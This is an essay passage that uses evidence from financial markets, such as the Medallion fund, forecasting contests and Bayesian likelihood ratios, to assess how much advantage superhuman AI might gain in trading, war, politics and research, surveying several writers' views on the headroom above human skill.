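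Contests of this kind suit language models better than Wang's trading test does, because a model that can look things up for an hour works much more like an analyst. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), for example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 can make up to 100 searches and page reads for each question.

A program can match professional forecasters without being able to beat a market price. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. A program that repeated the market price as its forecast would be as accurate as the market but earn nothing.

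A program can make money from a market without being more accurate than it. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents, and the program estimates a 70% chance. If the program and the market are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, the best estimate is about 65%, so each contract is worth about 5 cents more than it costs. If the program's estimate uses only information already reflected in the price, the best estimate is still 60% and there is no profit. We can't tell which case applies from the program's score against human forecasters. Researchers would have to check whether adding its forecasts to the price predicts outcomes better than the price alone.

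Contests also leave out the advantage programs have in volume. Ten professionals can carefully study perhaps a few hundred questions a year, while a program can study thousands a day. If AI forecasts do contain information that prices don't reflect, Grinold's rule implies that programs could profit from it much more steadily than the people they tied with.

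## What market evidence implies about superhuman AI

Someone who doubts that superhuman AI would gain much power could argue from financial markets as follows.

1. Markets pay more for skill than almost any other field.
2. They therefore attract very able people, who work with the best data and computers that money can buy.
3. Even so, few of these people beat the market for long.
4. So above the level of a good professional, extra skill earns little.
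5. So a trader with superhuman skill would earn little more than the best people do.
6. Wars, politics and business are also contests between able rivals, so superhuman skill would bring little advantage there either.

The premises about pay, talent and lasting winners are roughly true, although a fund manager's fee depends on how much money she attracts, so the best-paid managers need not be the best investors. The conclusions about skill are much more doubtful. Several well-known writers hold views that would support those conclusions, though mostly without mentioning markets.

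### Writers who expect little headroom

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people where speed matters, as in chess. But they think people are already close to the limit in many other areas, because most of the error in their judgments comes from randomness in the events themselves and can't be eliminated. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the forecasters work in teams with simple tools.

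Narayanan and Kapoor use elections as their example, not share prices. If their view also applied to markets, prices would be mostly random, and professionals would already predict nearly everything predictable about them.

Even if they are right about elections, this extension is risky, because a tiny gain in accuracy can be worth a lot to a trader. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who always gives a 50% chance that a price will rise scores 0.25. Someone who picks the right direction 50.75% of the time, Medallion's reported hit rate, and states that probability for each pick scores 0.24994. Contest judges would almost certainly call this a tie, and a critic could fairly say that both forecasters were close to the irreducible limit. But the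 better forecaster could become very rich if she made enough cheap trades.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that people have previously mistaken the limits of human ability for the limits of what is possible. Predictions of protein structure had stalled at about 40% accuracy until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years. Speed was not the main obstacle in either case. These examples are evidence against a general rule that people are near the limit, but they are weaker evidence about how well prices can be predicted. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and a proof is either valid or not, so neither task involves much randomness.

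Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the ability to process information helps less as goals become more distant, because the world is too chaotic to predict far ahead. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

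They expect AI to have its main advantage in short-term work, such as choosing shares to maximize next week's return. One of their examples of a long-term goal is maximizing a company's market value over the next decade. Their view therefore supports the claim that superhuman skill would bring little advantage in politics or in running a company, but gives little support to the separate claim that a superhuman trader would earn little.

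Renaissance's record fits this view fairly well, since Medallion's brief trades have earned far higher returns than the longer ones in the firm's outside funds. But the outside funds also make fewer bets, which could explain much of the difference. The Swedish scores are weak evidence too, because they only compare people with one another. One standard deviation between two people may be tiny compared with the gap between any person and a superhuman system.

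The political writer Curtis Yarvin makes a broader claim in Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence*. He thinks the smartest people are already near the point where more intelligence would add little, because intelligence is a way of finding patterns and few patterns are beyond a very smart person. He adds that intelligence can't replace missing information. If nobody has seen the Emperor of China's nose, a brilliant AI might estimate its length from his relatives' portraits and DNA, but his doctor could measure it more accurately with calipers.

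Yarvin doesn't discuss markets, but they are a problem for his claim about patterns. Many clever people with strong incentives had already searched prices for patterns, and Renaissance still found enough to make about $100 billion. His point about missing information is stronger. No analysis of public data could reliably reveal a takeover that two company boards agreed on in secret last night. Renaissance's success also began with measurement, since its staff collected and cleaned prices that most traders had not kept. But the staff had to realize those prices were worth collecting, and a more intelligent trader might be better at that too.

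### Prices as an example of superhuman prediction

Yudkowsky and Soares also start from the fact that prices are hard to beat, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they take markets as evidence that prediction can be far better than an individual's, because a price combines many people's knowledge far more effectively than a majority vote would.

The relative efficiency of prices is called epistemic because it concerns predictions. Instrumental efficiency concerns choices. Alice is instrumentally efficient relative to Bob if he can't predict where her choices go wrong, even though she may fall short of her goals. Both kinds of efficiency apply only within a particular domain.

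Prices can be efficient relative to someone even when they contain large errors. Suppose many shares trade at $100, and their true values differ from that price with a standard deviation of $10. The prices are efficient relative to an investor, Bob, if his best estimate of each error is always zero. A better forecaster who can predict just 5% of the variance in these errors would make estimates with a standard deviation of √0.05 × $10, or about $2.24, so she would often find shares that are about 2% too cheap or too expensive. We can't infer from Bob's failure whether such a forecaster could exist.

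Yudkowsky and Soares argue that relative efficiency requires a large gap in skill. You may usually lose to a slightly stronger chess player but still recognize some of their real blunders. If professionals can hardly ever identify errors in prices, prices must be much more accurate than any one professional's estimates. This argument probably overstates the gap for fund managers, some of whom find errors, though often only enough to cover their costs.

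In The Intrinsic Perspective's *RIP to the man who beat the efficient market hypothesis*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel treats Jim Simons, who far outperformed the market, as a symbol of how the right approach can achieve what was thought impossible. Hoel doesn't want to discard the efficient-market hypothesis altogether. He compares it to a 1989 theorem that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any function. The theorem was correct, but many researchers wrongly concluded from it that there was little to gain from other designs. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and his students stacked many layers and got much better results at recognizing images.

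Markets are a good comparison for supposed limits on AI, since the efficient-market hypothesis is a good guide for most investors even though the Medallion fund beat the market. But a few famous cases can't show how often such limits turn out to be false, because mathematicians who tried to beat the market and failed rarely get public attention.

Some participants in online forums about AI make bolder claims. One argues that a superintelligence trading a single large company's shares from 2010 to 2020 could have earned far more than 20% a year, even if all its information was a year old. Another guesses that an advanced AI could make 2% a day.

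Suppose such a system bets all its money once a day on whether a share will rise or fall, and the share has a daily volatility of 1.5%, so that it moves by about 1.2% on an average day. To grow its money by 20% a year before costs, the system would have to be right about 53.5% of the time. To double its money every year, it would have to be right about 62% of the time. It couldn't average 2% a day this way, because even perfect foresight would earn only about 1.2%. To reach 2%, it would have to borrow money or keep switching to shares that were about to move a lot.

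A hit rate of 53.5% is far above Medallion's reported 50.75%, and nobody knows whether the share price of one large company is predictable enough to allow it. The forum writers may be right, but they assume that headroom is large and give no evidence for it.

### Beating people without earning more than they did

Grace takes a position between these views. She thinks AI systems can probably beat people in a zero-sum contest but can't get more out of it than people did. She imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defense attorneys, with everything else unchanged.

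How much a trading firm gains from superhuman AI depends on what its rivals have. If every large firm has an equally good system, their advantages cancel, as the paradox of skill implies. If one firm has a much better system than the others, it could collect profits that thousands of traders now share, and make its rivals lose more until they gave up and bought index funds. Grace's limit therefore applies to all traders together, not to any one of them.

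Barak and Edelman expect future AI systems to compete against people who have powerful AI tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that it is useful to call AI more intelligent than people using AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* responds with the history of chess. The former world champion Garry Kasparov promoted human-computer teams from 1998, but by around 2013 the person no longer added anything. If trading develops the same way, competition between AI systems could keep profits low even if people no longer made any decisions, so low profits would not be evidence that people were still close to the best performance.

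Grace also argues that people owe their power less to individual intelligence than to the knowledge they share. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A market price likewise draws on the work of thousands of people, so a system only somewhat cleverer than one analyst should usually lose to the market. However, a firm can run many copies of a program, and ten thousand copies that each studied a different company and shared their findings would be a much stronger competitor.

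### How strongly the records favor either side

A fact supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. This is a useful test of the inference from "few people beat the market for long" to "extra skill earns little."

If nobody could do much better than a typical professional, Medallion's record would be nearly impossible without massive misreporting, so 1 in 1,000 would be a generous estimate of its probability. If there is plenty of room above the typical professional, the chance that some firm would find a way to use it and keep its methods secret for thirty years might be 1 in 5. On these estimates, the record is 200 times as probable if there is plenty of room as it is if there is little. Even someone who was 90% sure at first that there was little room should end up about 96% sure that there is plenty.

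A defender of the argument could reply that the best firms, not typical professionals, are at the limit. That claim would still support the conclusion about superhuman traders, but it is much harder to test. Here, headroom is small if a perfect trader using public information could earn at most twice as much as the best firms, and large if she could earn at least five times as much. The table gives rough guesses at how likely the main facts would be in each case.

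| Fact | If headroom is small | If headroom is large | Ratio (large to small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most funds trail an index | 95% | 95% | 1.0 |
| Mutual funds that win rarely keep winning | 80% | 70% | 0.9 |
| Published patterns hardly pay in larger companies' shares | 70% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Ordinary language models show no clear edge | 95% | 85% | 0.9 |
| One firm stays far ahead of most others for 30 years | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
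| That firm nearly triples its annual profit after 2005 | 25% | 60% | 2.4 |

Most funds would trail an index whether pricing errors were plentiful or rare, because of Sharpe's arithmetic and fees, so their doing so is not evidence for either. The low persistence of mutual fund performance is only slightly better evidence, since fund growth and competition from equally skilled rivals can keep a lot of skill from showing up in returns. The decline in profits from published patterns is more informative. Traders could have removed the easy patterns and left harder ones, but if pricing errors were plentiful, more of the published patterns would probably still be profitable.

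Medallion's long lead over other firms is some evidence of room above it, because if the best firms were close to a limit, we might expect several to bunch together just below it. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, since a firm that guards its methods well could be alone near the limit. The growth in Medallion's profits is stronger evidence, because a firm already near the limit in 2005 would have had trouble earning so much more afterward.

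Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives about 2, so someone who began at 50% should end up about 67% confident that headroom is large. But larger markets and heavier borrowing may fully explain the growth in Medallion's profits, in which case the last ratio should be about 1 and the final confidence about 46%. Two of the facts also concern the same firm, so they are not fully independent evidence. Market records therefore give strong evidence of room above typical professionals, but only weak evidence about room above the best.

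### Starting with a million dollars

Another way to judge a gap in skill is by how large a handicap the stronger player could overcome. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Magnus Carlsen could start a game of chess without one of his rooks and still beat most people. In markets, the natural handicap is to start with less money.

Suppose a trader as good as Medallion starts with $1 million and her rivals have $10 billion each. Medallion's gross returns from 1988 to 2018 compound at about 63.3% a year, slightly less than their simple average of 66%. To grow 10,000-fold at that rate, she would need

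ln(10,000) / ln(1.633) = 9.21 / 0.490 ≈ 19 years

An index fund returning 10% a year would take about 97 years.

Her compounding has to stop at about $10 billion, the size at which Medallion's owners cap their fund. She could still make around $6.3 billion a year, but reinvesting it in the same trades would reduce her returns. A rival who had left $10 billion in an index fund earning 10% would have about $60 billion by then. The trader would have become extremely rich despite an enormous handicap, but her $10 billion would be only about 0.025% of a $40 trillion stock market.

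A real newcomer would grow more slowly. Medallion could borrow heavily because lenders trusted its record, but a trader with $1 million would get worse terms. If she could borrow only enough to earn half of Medallion's average return, she would need more than 30 years to reach $10 billion. She would also have to pay for data and staff out of a much smaller fund.

A superhuman trader could reach the limit sooner. At the 2% a day guessed on the forum, $1 million would become $10 billion in 465 trading days, or less than two years. Her limit would also be higher, because a trader's best order size grows with the square of her edge and her profit with the cube. With twice Medallion's edge in the same trades, she might be able to invest about $40 billion and earn eight times Medallion's profit, as long as the trades didn't become too large for the market.

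*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on why AI might be powerful despite diminishing returns, argues that small advantages matter partly because they compound. It says a 1% annual edge in the stock market is worth a billionaire's fortune. That seems right, since 1% of $10 billion is $100 million a year. But compounding works only while there is room to invest more. After that, the trader would have to put her profits into something else, such as buying companies or paying for research, and how much power she gained would depend on how well she did outside the markets.

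### From markets to wars, politics and research

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about why some human institutions make obvious mistakes and others don't. In a passage reproduced in Quotables' *What capitalism is good at* (2018), he contrasts the efficiency of share prices with two weaker properties.

- **Inexploitability:** you may be able to tell that some houses are overpriced, but you can't profit by selling them short.
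- **Adequacy:** a medical system may waste a lot of money, but it at least doesn't ignore a well-known way to save ten thousand lives for ten dollars each.

According to *Book Review*, Yudkowsky considers the short-term relative prices of heavily traded assets the most efficient in the world. If he is right, markets are the hardest place to find human mistakes. The Medallion fund still found many there, so we should expect a superhuman system to find far more in politics, medicine or business.

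However, someone who finds a mistake can't always gain from it. *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of Yudkowsky's book, discusses the European Central Bank. He thinks an outsider can sometimes demonstrate the bank's errors, but the outsider can't set its interest rates. The chapter also warns against assuming that you can win just by doing better on the measure you care about. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* notes that a company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive, even though investors had known about the executive's mistakes for years. They had no way to profit from correcting those mistakes. An AI that only advised investors would have the same problem, but an AI that ran the company could correct the mistakes itself.

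The table compares markets with other contests on the features that seem most important for this question.

| | Markets | War | Politics | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a public best estimate to rely on? | Yes, the price | No | Partly, from polls | Partly, from publications |
| Can weaker competitors avoid the contest? | Yes, with index funds | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| How quickly do competitors learn whether they were right? | Seconds to years | Months to decades | Months to decades | Hours to decades |
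| Can winners create new value? | A little | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |

Markets protect weak competitors unusually well. An investor who knows nothing about companies can buy an index fund and get almost the same return as the average professional, because prices already reflect what the professionals know. A country under attack has no public price that summarizes its enemy's plans, and it can't choose to receive the average result of all wars. Copying is also harder in war, because an army may keep a new weapon or tactic secret until it uses it. A more intelligent competitor might therefore gain much more from war than from trading.

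On the other hand, markets are an unusually good place to become superhuman. A trading program can make thousands of predictions a day and soon find out which were right. Detecting an edge as small as Medallion's reported one takes about 18,000 independent observations, far more than the number of wars between modern states. A larger edge takes fewer, and about 100 would be enough to distinguish a 60% hit rate from a coin toss. But weapons change, so the lessons of a war fought with rifles may not apply to one fought with drones.

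Barak and Edelman describe a related problem with training AI to carry out long plans. If each step of a plan has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of learning anything useful from the result shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 10% chance at each step, a ten-step plan avoids dead ends about 35% of the time, and a fifty-step plan only 0.5% of the time. A government can't restart a failed negotiation the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move. An AI might get around this by learning from simulations or history, but its success would then depend on how closely they matched the real situation.

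Scientific research differs from trading mainly in that it can create new value. Two firms that discover the same mispricing have to share a fixed profit, while two laboratories that discover different drugs can both benefit patients and earn money. Grace's limit on zero-sum contests therefore doesn't apply to most research. But she expects progress to be slow where thinking isn't the main obstacle, and gives medicine as an example. An AI that designed a perfect drug in a minute would still have to wait for the results of clinical trials.
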